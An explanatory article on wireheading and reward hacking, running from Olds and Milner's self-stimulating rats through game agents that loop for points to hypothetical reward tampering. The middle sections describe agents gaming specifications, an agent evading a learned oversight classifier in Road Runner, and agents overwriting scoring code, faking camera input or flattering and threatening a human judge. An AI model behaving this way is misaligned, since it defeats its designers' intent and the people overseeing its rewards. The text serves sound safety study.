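# Wireheading and the narrow proxy for enjoyment: from game agents that loop for points to a superintelligence that replays one level for ever

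## Background: reward signals, values and brain stimulation

Wireheading means producing reward without the things that normally lead to it. In animals and people, the word refers to direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. In machines, it refers to a learning system interfering with its own reward in order to get more of it. AI safety researchers treat machine wireheading as a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without producing what its designers wanted.

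Much of the discussion draws on two examples. The first is a laboratory rat that presses a lever, in some cases thousands of times an hour, to send a current into its own brain. The second is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, in which a civilisation finds the most exciting level of the most exciting video game and replays it for ever. The rat gets the reward without the food or mate that would normally produce it. The civilisation does play the level, and may enjoy it, but has lost nearly everything else that people care about.

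### The rats of Olds and Milner

James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain research, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, made the discovery by accident in the early 1950s while working under Donald Hebb in Montreal. They meant to put electrodes into the midbrain of rats and see how stimulation there affected behaviour. Norgren, who later studied in Olds's laboratory and heard the story from him, reports in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) that Olds's first attempt at the surgery missed. The electrode ended up well forward, in the forebrain. Olds set the rat on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did so whenever the rat stood in a certain corner, it kept going back to that corner, and if he chose a new spot, its preference moved there. X-ray images suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, a region just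 above the hypothalamus, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* records that nobody ever definitively verified the position. The rat died before the tests were over, and its brain could not be recovered.

To persuade other psychologists that this was ordinary learning, the two men moved to a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal earns a reward by pressing a lever. Milner built it because the laboratory did not own one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the results from a larger group of rats. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a commentary from Stanford, describes the procedure. Each press sent current to the electrode during a three-hour acquisition period, but the lever did nothing during a 30-minute extinction period. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals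 in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current than without it, and as punishing if it pressed less. At many sites the current made no difference.

For four rats with septal electrodes, the share was 75 to 92 per cent with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. (These figures are secondhand, from SimpleStudy, a site of school revision notes.) Olds and Milner wrote that in such animals "the control exercised over the animal's behavior by means of this reward is extreme".

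The press rates that people usually quote are a different measure from the share of intervals. They come from the years that followed, and Olds (1958) collected them in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. By then a pedal had replaced the lever, and each press gave at most half a second of current. The rate depended heavily on the electrode's position.

| Condition or electrode site | Presses per hour |
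|---|---|
| No current, first hour | about 25 |
| No current, later hours | about 5 or fewer |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |

Olds considered whether the rats were pressing out of some compulsion brought on by the small box, and not to get the current. To check, he had hungry rats run through a maze to reach a pedal. Their first run each day, before they had felt any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days, as they learned where the pedal was and went to it. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at the opposite lever. The experimenters raised the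 shock to its feet until it gave up. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the brain current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

In some animals, the appetite for stimulation had limits. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in a 24-hour session. Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation, and it occurred in the region that had made the 1954 paper famous. By contrast, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

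*When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain and let him activate the electrodes with a lever and a button.

Press counts measure how hard an animal will work, and for decades most neuroscientists assumed they also measured pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, shared that assumption until his own results changed his mind. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. Berridge judged liking in rats by their facial reactions, much as parents do with babies. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, while bitter tastes make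 them gape and shake their heads. When his group destroyed nearly all of a rat's dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, the rat lost all motivation to eat but still showed normal liking for sweetness. Using an electrode to promote dopamine release made the rat want intensely to eat, but it liked the food no more than before.

Not everyone accepts a clean split between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls in which the same goal accounts for both the work an animal does to get a reward and its emotion on receiving it, and calls the dissociation "apparent". Berridge's experiments still show that we can't infer bliss from frantic pressing alone, so it remains an open question whether Olds's rats enjoyed the current as well as wanting it.

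The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's fiction. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first printed in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as *The Organleggers*, a detective finds a friend dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles, with a transformer plugged into the back of his head. The man has apparently starved while the device stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's stories explain the addiction by describing rats that pressed a lever and ignored food until they died. Rats do choose stimulation over food and water, as *Dopamine and Beyond* notes, though the rat that pressed for 26 hours stopped to sleep. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the word to machines.

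### Reinforcement learning in one small game

The machines in this report mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a number, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in the long run. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans, a task that is convenient to treat as a game.

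At each step the robot is in some *state*, which here is its battery level, high or low. It then picks an *action*, which can be searching for cans, waiting for somebody to bring one, or going back to its base to recharge. After the action it receives a number, the *reward signal*. The *reward function* is the rule that computes this number from what has happened, and in this game it gives one point for each can collected. The robot's *policy* is its own rule for choosing actions ("search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low"). Training changes the policy but leaves the reward function as the designers wrote it.

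An agent that cared only about the next number would often do badly, because a search on a low battery may bring in cans now and leave the robot stranded. So the agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter handbook chapter, gives the formula, which for rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on comes to

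G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

An example with invented numbers shows how the discount factor γ can change the best policy even when the robot, the cans and the reward function stay the same. Suppose that a search always finds three cans, that a search on a high battery leaves it low, and that a search on a low battery ends the game. Recharging takes one step and earns nothing. The robot's battery is low. If it searches at once, its return is 3. If it recharges first and then alternates between searching and recharging for ever, its rewards run 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, and its return is 3γ / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 that return is about 14.2, so recharging first is much better.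 With γ = 0.5 it is 2, so searching at once is better, even though it ends the game. The two policies have equal returns when γ is about 0.62.

Discounting also keeps the return finite in a game with no last step. One point per step for ever adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The formula reduces rewards only for delay, not for repetition, so the thousandth can earns the same point as the first, even if the robot finds it in the same corner by the same route. If a loop yields enough reward, repeating it for ever is the best policy available, and an agent that does so has learned its task correctly, as measured by the return.

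### The signal, the function and the value

The robot's owners wanted a tidy office, not points. A tidy office was the *intended value*, which is what the designers, or the people a system affects, actually want. Tidiness is hard to measure, so the designers counted cans. The can count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended value. In everyday talk, "the reward" can mean the value, the function or the signal, but the function can differ from the value, and the signal from the function.

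Suppose the robot learns to tip its cans back onto the floor and collect them again. The reward function awards a point for every can, as written, and the signal carries those points accurately. The office is no tidier, because the function poorly specified what the owners wanted. Game-playing programs have done much the same thing. In a well-known case, a program steering a racing boat circled for points and never finished the race.

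Suppose instead that the robot finds the wire between its can counter and its learning program and sends pulses down it. The signal shows a stream of cans, though the robot has collected none. A better-written rule than one point per can would not have helped, because the pulses bypass the rule. Similarly, the electrode in Olds's rat produced the effect of a reward without food.

Yudkowsky's player is a similar case to the robot that tips out its cans, because the excitement is real and the level produces it every time. Excitement is a fair sign of a good game, and perhaps of a good afternoon, among people who also have friends, work and other games. It becomes a bad guide when a powerful system maximises it and disregards everything else.

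A *superintelligence* is a machine intelligence, still hypothetical, that far exceeds the ablest people in practically every kind of thinking, including science, planning and persuasion. The term describes a system's abilities, not its goals. An office robot with a bad reward function wastes electricity, but a superintelligence with an equally bad goal could rearrange much of the world to suit it, and its makers might not be able to correct the mistake afterwards.

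The can count works well enough as a proxy for tidiness as long as the robot only picks up litter. Whether it stops tracking tidiness must therefore depend on what else the robot can do and on how hard training pushes the count upward.

A system trained with a reward signal will not necessarily seek reward or try to trigger the signal directly. The signal adjusted the robot's policy, but the resulting policy might aim at cans, a tidy floor, the reading on the counter, or nothing that counts as an aim.

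The rat experiments are little help in working out what people would lose if a machine aims for enjoyment itself and succeeds, since the rats may not have enjoyed the current at all. The harder case is a future with an enormous amount of real enjoyment that comes from the same level every time.

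## Game-playing programs that repeat a scoring loop

### CoastRunners

OpenAI, an American AI company, trained the racing boat that circled for points in the game CoastRunners. Most people who play the game think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei dated 21 December 2016, OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. It put the game into an internal benchmark for racing agents and used the score as the reward.

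During training, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and driving the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. The post does not include the number of players or training runs used to calculate the average.

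If finishing the course cannot earn as many points as circling in the lagoon, longer training would not have corrected the circling and would probably have made the circles neater. The targets work well enough as a score for people, because people who enter a boat race also want to finish it, but the agent was trained only on points.

Clark and Amodei suggested three lines of research, besides writing reward functions more carefully. An agent could imitate human players instead of maximising a score, and it would then try to finish the race, because nearly all human players do. People could judge the agent's play or share the controls, and Clark and Amodei guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the point of a race is usually to finish it.

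They also saw how the third idea could go wrong. An agent that has played many racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road may treat leaving the road as minor even where it is serious, and a learned reward function can have other faults. OpenAI reported no test of the three ideas on CoastRunners. Imitation has another drawback, because a program that copies people can't be expected to drive better than they do.

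### When a loop beats a finish

The discounted return shows how large a prize for finishing would have to be. Suppose that a lap takes 10 steps and pays 1 point at its end. It is convenient here to discount from the moment of decision, so that a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value. (The formula given earlier left the first reward undiscounted. The change multiplies every return by γ, so it affects no comparison.) Laps repeated for ever are then worth

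γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

Now suppose the finish line is 100 steps away and crossing it ends the game. A prize of P points there is worth γ¹⁰⁰P when the agent decides. Finishing is the better policy only if γ¹⁰⁰P exceeds the value of the laps.

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping for ever | Prize at which finishing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | about 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | about 250 |
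| 0.99 | 9.5 | about 26 |
| 0.999 | 99 | about 110 |
| 0.9999 | 999 | about 1,010 |

A prize of 11 points for finishing is too small at every discount factor, though a designer might think it enough because the trip to the finish takes as long as ten laps. The required prize is smallest near γ = 0.99, where it is about 26 points. At lower values, the finish is so far off that discounting removes nearly all of the prize's value, and the agent prefers even a low-value loop because its points come sooner. As γ rises from 0.99 toward 1, the agent gives more weight to the future and the required prize grows without limit, because the value of the loop does too, while a one-time prize can never be worth more than its face value.

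A time limit can make finishing worthwhile. With 1,000 steps and no discounting, an agent that only loops earns 100 points. If it does 90 laps and then heads for the finish, it earns 90 points plus the prize, so finishing is better if the prize is worth more than 10 points. But the best policy is then to loop in the lagoon for 900 steps and collect the prize at the last possible moment, which may not be what the designer wanted.

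### Road Runner, Q*bert and Tetris

Some agents repeat a loop even though another policy would score more. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the Coyote that chases the Road Runner. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that earlier researchers had already seen. The agent learns to die at a precise moment, which makes it repeat part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on Level 2. It would score less on Level 2 only because it has not yet learned to play that level, which takes a long time. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score, though a very different policy would raise it. They think a human player would never get stuck there.

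A better learner might therefore master Level 2 and stop dying, whereas a better learner in CoastRunners would have stayed in the lagoon.

Saunders and colleagues tried to block the exploit. One of them watched a fresh agent for four and a half hours and stopped it whenever it was about to die on Level 1. They then trained an image classifier to imitate these interventions and replace the human overseer. The classifier stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looked unlike other positions on the screen, which is presumably why the classifier missed it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training examples and trained it again. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with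 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

Agents trained without discounting also found loops in Q*bert, another Atari game. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained these agents with an evolution strategy in *Back to Basics*. The program makes 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes, plays one episode with each, and blends the 50 best into the next network. It ranks the copies by their total score over an episode of at most 25,000 steps, so a late point counts as much as an early one.

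One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed, and the points for killing it earned the agent an extra life, which replaced the one it had just lost. The agent kept repeating this cycle. The researchers had let each episode run through several lives so that agents could learn strategies that spanned more than one life, as this one did.

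Another agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the second round, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they began. The best of their three Q*bert runs averaged about 263,000 points, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so whether training finds such a loop can depend heavily on luck.

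In an older case, from 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. In Tetris, where the player loses when the falling blocks pile up and leave no room, the program paused the game when it was about to lose and left it paused indefinitely. Murphy compared it to the computer in the film *WarGames*, which concludes that the only winning move is not to play. Pausing earned no points, but it prevented the loss. A loop can therefore be the best policy even if it scores few or no points, as long as every other available option is worse.

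The agents in these cases satisfied the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is how *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title. None of these cases is wireheading in the sense used here, because the agents only played the games and never interfered with how they received their rewards.

### The boat race on a small board

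In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind built a version of CoastRunners small enough to check by hand. It is a *gridworld*, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The track consists of eight squares around a wall, and four of them carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. A separate performance function, which the agent never sees, counts clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion over 100 steps.

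The agent can sail round the track, or it can step onto an arrow, back off and step on again. Stepping onto an arrow earns 3 points, and every step loses 1. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping on and off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, which is the same rate. The rewards also come in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1, so the two policies have equal returns at every discount factor.

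Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the board for a million steps each, and both learned to step back and forth on the arrows instead of finishing the race. Looping and sailing round earn equal reward, so the agents most likely learned the loop because it is easier to find by chance, as it takes two correct moves and a lap takes eight. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than sailing round. They admit that such tests can seem unfair, but they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter.

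Agents trained on the board still find the loop when researchers use it today. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an experiment that required ten well-behaved boats. They were trained on the hidden measure, because a network trained only on the visible reward learns the exploit by itself.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao translated the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They first tested four models from 2025 that had no training on the game, then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Each game lasted 50 steps, so by the arithmetic above, either policy could earn a visible reward of at most 25. A boat that never turned back would score about 50 on the hidden measure.

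| Model and condition | Visible reward | Hidden measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained on the game | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the game | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, untrained on the game | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| The same model, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the game | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
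| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao illustrate reward hacking with a game played by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. After step 36 it moved back and forth between two squares, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. The label "reward hacking" is hard to accept here. The prompt included the board, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but no mention of a reward, so the model could hardly have been exploiting a rule that nobody had told it. It also collected little reward, with an average of 9.4, well short of 25.

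Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct did even worse, losing about 20 points a game. Çağatan and Zhao call its play a clear exploit, but the losses look more like confusion. It made real progress once they told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before each move, sailed about six laps a game without that instruction.

The training experiment is much better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training method plays several games from the same start and reinforces those that earn more than the others. Before training, all four models did badly on both measures, so they had no profitable loop already. After training, they stepped back and forth on a single arrow. The researchers stopped the 14-billion-parameter run early to save money, but by then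 its results looked the same as those of the 7-billion-parameter run.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. They say the models find the loop at once, training reinforces it, and the models never try a lap. That may well be how the models learned to loop, but more exploration would not necessarily have stopped them, because a lap would have earned the same reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned 24 points, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got from stepping on and off.

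Several attempted remedies also failed. Çağatan and Zhao tried a longer memory of past moves, finer credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration, but none of these removed the bad strategies. They tested these three only on other gridworlds, though they also tested a bonus for varied behaviour on the boat race. A small bonus made no difference, and a large one made the models produce nonsense.

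*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts the boat race as an office job handling tickets, in which the agent can game the count of resolved tickets. The equivalent of stepping on and off an arrow might be closing a ticket, reopening it and closing it again.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers ran into loops like these well before CoastRunners. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable.

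Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a distant goal are called *shaping* rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell discussed the bicycle in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) and worked out a form of shaping that is safe to add. The designers first give every state s a score F(s), which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

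γF(s′) − F(s)

Researchers call F a *potential*, by analogy with height in physics. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as he has descended.

Take a loop of three states, A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3. A reward like the one for the bicycle would pay 1 point for the move from A to B, 1 for the move from B to C and nothing for the return to A, so the agent could earn 2 points a lap for ever. With the shaping term and γ = 0.9, the three moves pay as follows:

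- A to B: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- B to C: 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7
- C to A: 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1

Discounted to the start of the lap, they come to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2.1 = −0.271. The return to A takes back everything the agent gained on the way up, and slightly more. The same sum in symbols shows why:

[γF(B) − F(A)] + γ[γF(C) − F(B)] + γ²[γF(A) − F(C)] = γ³F(A) − F(A)

The scores of B and C each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. When the agent starts a second lap, the term γ³F(A) cancels in the same way. Over endless laps, only −F(A) remains, which is −1 in this example.

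Any other endless route from A also adds −F(A), as long as the scores stay within some fixed range, because the intermediate scores cancel and discounting shrinks the last one to nothing. The shaping term therefore shifts the return of every policy from A by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If A had scored −1, circling would have gained a point overall, but so would every other policy. In a game that can end, the designers must also give the final state a score of 0, or the agent could gain by choosing where to stop.

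Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes which policy is best in some environment. A designer who does not know the environment in advance therefore has to use this form to be sure of leaving the best policy unchanged.

This solves the problem for the bicycle. If F measures closeness to the goal, an agent that rides away from the goal loses the reward it gained by riding towards it, so an ordinary reward for reaching the goal determines which policy is best.

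Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem in CoastRunners. OpenAI could have scored each position by its distance along the course and added the resulting shaping term to the points for targets. That might have helped early in training, and with luck the boat might have settled into racing before it found the lagoon. But the fault was in the base score, and the shaping term would have shifted the returns of racing and circling equally. If circling was the best policy on points alone, the theorem guarantees that it would have remained the best.

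Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the problem with their boat race is that its reward is not potential-shaped. The points for arrows do lack that form, but adding a shaping term based on a potential over the squares of the board would not have produced a race either. A lap ends on the square where it began, so the shaping term would give the agent no more reason to sail a lap than to step back and forth. A reward for laps has to give a positive total for going round in a circle. The hidden performance function adds to the score for each clockwise move and subtracts for each counter-clockwise one, so stepping on and off an arrow scores zero while a lap counts in full. To get that result from the visible reward, the designers would have had to change the base reward itself.

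## How gaming a reward differs from tampering with it

The boat in CoastRunners hit real targets, and the game counted them correctly. A more capable program might instead raise its score by interfering with the count. Both faults can produce the same score, but they need different repairs.

### The boat race with more parts

In a hypothetical version of the race with more equipment, a camera films the water, and a scoring program uses the film to award one point for each target that falls. A wire carries the points to the learning program that steers the boat. A judge watches some of the races and adjusts the scoring program when she thinks it has made a mistake. The designers want the boat to race well.

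If the boat circles in the lagoon, all of this equipment works. The targets fall, the camera shows them falling, the scoring program follows its rule, and the wire carries the correct number. The only fault is in the rule, which rewards hitting targets when the designers wanted the boat to race. Exploiting a flawed reward function that works as written is called *specification gaming*.

Now suppose the steering program can write to the computer's memory. It could change the scoring program to award a million points for every frame of film, or leave that program alone and overwrite the score it sends. Both are *reward tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the machinery that produces its reward.

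In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by making one of the designers' assumptions fail. Designers assume, for example, that the agent will not alter the scoring code or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code from inside the game by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

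The steering program might instead tow a screen in front of the camera and play a film of falling targets on it. The scoring program would then apply its rule correctly to a false picture. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the function's input. The agent changes how the function's observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task, by more than the designers intended to allow. A camera that swings a little as the boat turns is within the allowed range. The definition has to mention the features that matter because the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, even when that is a screen.

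Finally, the steering program might flatter, mislead or threaten the judge until she adjusts the scoring program in its favour. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as tampering with the function, because the judge's corrections determine what the function becomes. They also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and if the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, they are already tampering with their reward.

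### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The boat can also fail through *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it learns the wrong goal even though the reward rule is correct and nothing has interfered with the reward. Suppose the designers drop the targets and reward the boat only for finishing the race. Every training course happens to end at a red buoy, and the boat learns to head for red buoys. On a new course with a red buoy in a harbour halfway round, it steers skilfully into the harbour and stays there.

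*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a real agent with this fault. A video game rewarded it only for collecting a coin. During training the coin normally lay at the end of the level, and the agent learned to reach the end instead of to collect the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to show that a perfectly specified goal is not enough.

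*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem by three conditions that hold in a new situation: the system is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal. The first condition excludes incompetence, such as a boat that runs aground because it has never met shallow water. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction and warns that improvements that normally help a system in new situations may do harm when it is pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a boat that predicts currents better will reach the wrong buoy more reliably.

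This distinction is hard to apply in practice. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), nobody can yet show conclusively that the systems in such examples have learned a goal at all, and in real settings a wrong goal may often also make a system less capable.

The circling boat and the tampering boats all collect a great many points, but the boat in the harbour collects none because it never finishes, so it has not hacked its reward.

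*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a boat has learned to raise the number on the wire that carries its reward. It races well as long as racing is the only way to raise the number, and stops racing once it can reach the wire. The goal it has learned matches the signal that trained it but not what the designers wanted.

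### Strict and loose uses of "wireheading"

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, distinguish what an agent does to the world from what it does to its own parts. In the simplest theoretical models, an agent's actions can change only the world outside it. A real program runs on a computer that is part of that world, so its actions may also reach the machinery that produces its reward. An agent that acts only on the outside world does not wirehead, however strange its behaviour. Majha and colleagues therefore call the circling boat a classic example of misspecification, not wireheading.

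They list six things that an agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the agent's belief about the world, and the process that updates its beliefs. What the agent gains depends on how the reward is calculated. If the reward is based on the camera image, a false picture raises it. If the designers base the reward on the agent's beliefs, covering the lens may gain nothing, because the agent need not believe that the targets have fallen. But the agent could then edit the memory that holds its beliefs.

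Majha and colleagues demonstrated some of these cases with simulated agents on square boards between 7 and 20 squares wide. The agents searched for a tile that dispensed reward. An agent that stepped on a separate blue tile replaced its reward signal with the largest number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. In other versions, the blue tile altered the reward function, the observations or the process behind them. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but they took it consistently once the researchers let them plan far enough ahead. This result is unsurprising, because Majha and colleagues had built the opportunity into the board. They say that wireheading is almost by definition the sensible choice for an agent that maximises reward.

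They also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two ways an agent's goals can depart from its designers'. The boat in the harbour looks like a counterexample, because its reward function is correct and it has not tampered with its own parts.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary reward hacking from wireheading. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, but that measurement is a poor guide to what they wanted. In wireheading, the agent manipulates the measurement itself. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading?* also reserves the word for cases in which something stimulates the reward mechanism directly.

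Popular writing often ignores this difference. Moynihan and Sandberg's *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?* compares the CoastRunners boat to Olds's rats and reports that some AI researchers call what they have in common "wireheading". The Next Web's version of the article, *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), describes a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. It treats "wireheading", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as names for the same glitch. Tyler's *The Wirehead Problem* stretches the comparison to bank robbers and counterfeiters, who get money without doing the productive work that society meant the money to encourage.

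The rat and the boat both repeat one act and neglect everything else, but only the rat's reward bypassed what normally earns it. To resemble the rat, the boat would have to write numbers directly into its own reward signal.

### Raising the air pressure

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, tested the meaning of the word on a series of cases in *Defining AI wireheading*. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising the air pressure. It could do any of the following:

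- rewrite its internal reward counter
- alter the wire that feeds the counter
- threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire
- take over all the barometers in the world and set them to read high
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which raises the pressure everywhere

Armstrong calls all of these except the carbon dioxide clear cases of wireheading. Most of them have a counterpart in the boat race, where the camera corresponds to the barometers. The domes are different because a barometer inside one correctly measures the high pressure around it, but its reading no longer indicates the pressure anywhere else.

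Armstrong's definition of wireheading covers the domes. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the intended goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that the designers meant to measure the goal, and the channel then no longer measures it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing it measures. Raising the pressure by 1 per cent takes roughly 12 grams of air in a dome of one cubic metre, but about 50 trillion tonnes of gas in the whole atmosphere.

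The carbon dioxide example is therefore not wireheading, because the AI really does change the atmosphere, on the same scale as the goal. It is still a failure, because the designers presumably wanted both pleasant weather and breathable air. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a *perverse instantiation*, a result that satisfies the letter of a goal in a way the people who set it would reject. Circling for targets in the boat race is the same kind of failure.

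The domes also show that the boundary cannot be sharp. If they grew until they merged into one dome around the planet, with extra air pumped in, Armstrong would not call that wireheading. Somewhere between the small domes and the single large one, it becomes unclear whether the term applies. A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be right, and it would make borderline cases rare, but a definition still has to deal with a city-sized dome.

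Majha and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They loosely define the observation as whatever part of the world directly affects the agent's sensors, and they admit that its boundary is hard to choose. The air inside a small dome would presumably count as observation, but the air inside a dome over a city might not.

Armstrong also thinks the CoastRunners agent is probably not wireheading, but for a different reason from Majha and colleagues. The boat's world is simple, and going round hitting targets is roughly what the agent was meant to do. He contrasts this with SimCity, where the player builds a city and balances taxes, population and amenities. If an agent could get a high score in SimCity by going in circles, he would be more inclined to call it wireheading, because the score is meant to reflect much more than that. Under Majha and colleagues' test, the SimCity agent would be gaming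 a badly written score, just like the boat, because it has not tampered with any of its own parts.

### What the designers meant to measure

The same act can be wireheading or good work, depending on what the designers wanted. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI that is rewarded when a human tester presses a button. If the AI tricks the tester into pressing it, that looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want him to press the button and leave. Then the same software, using the same trick, has done exactly what they wanted.

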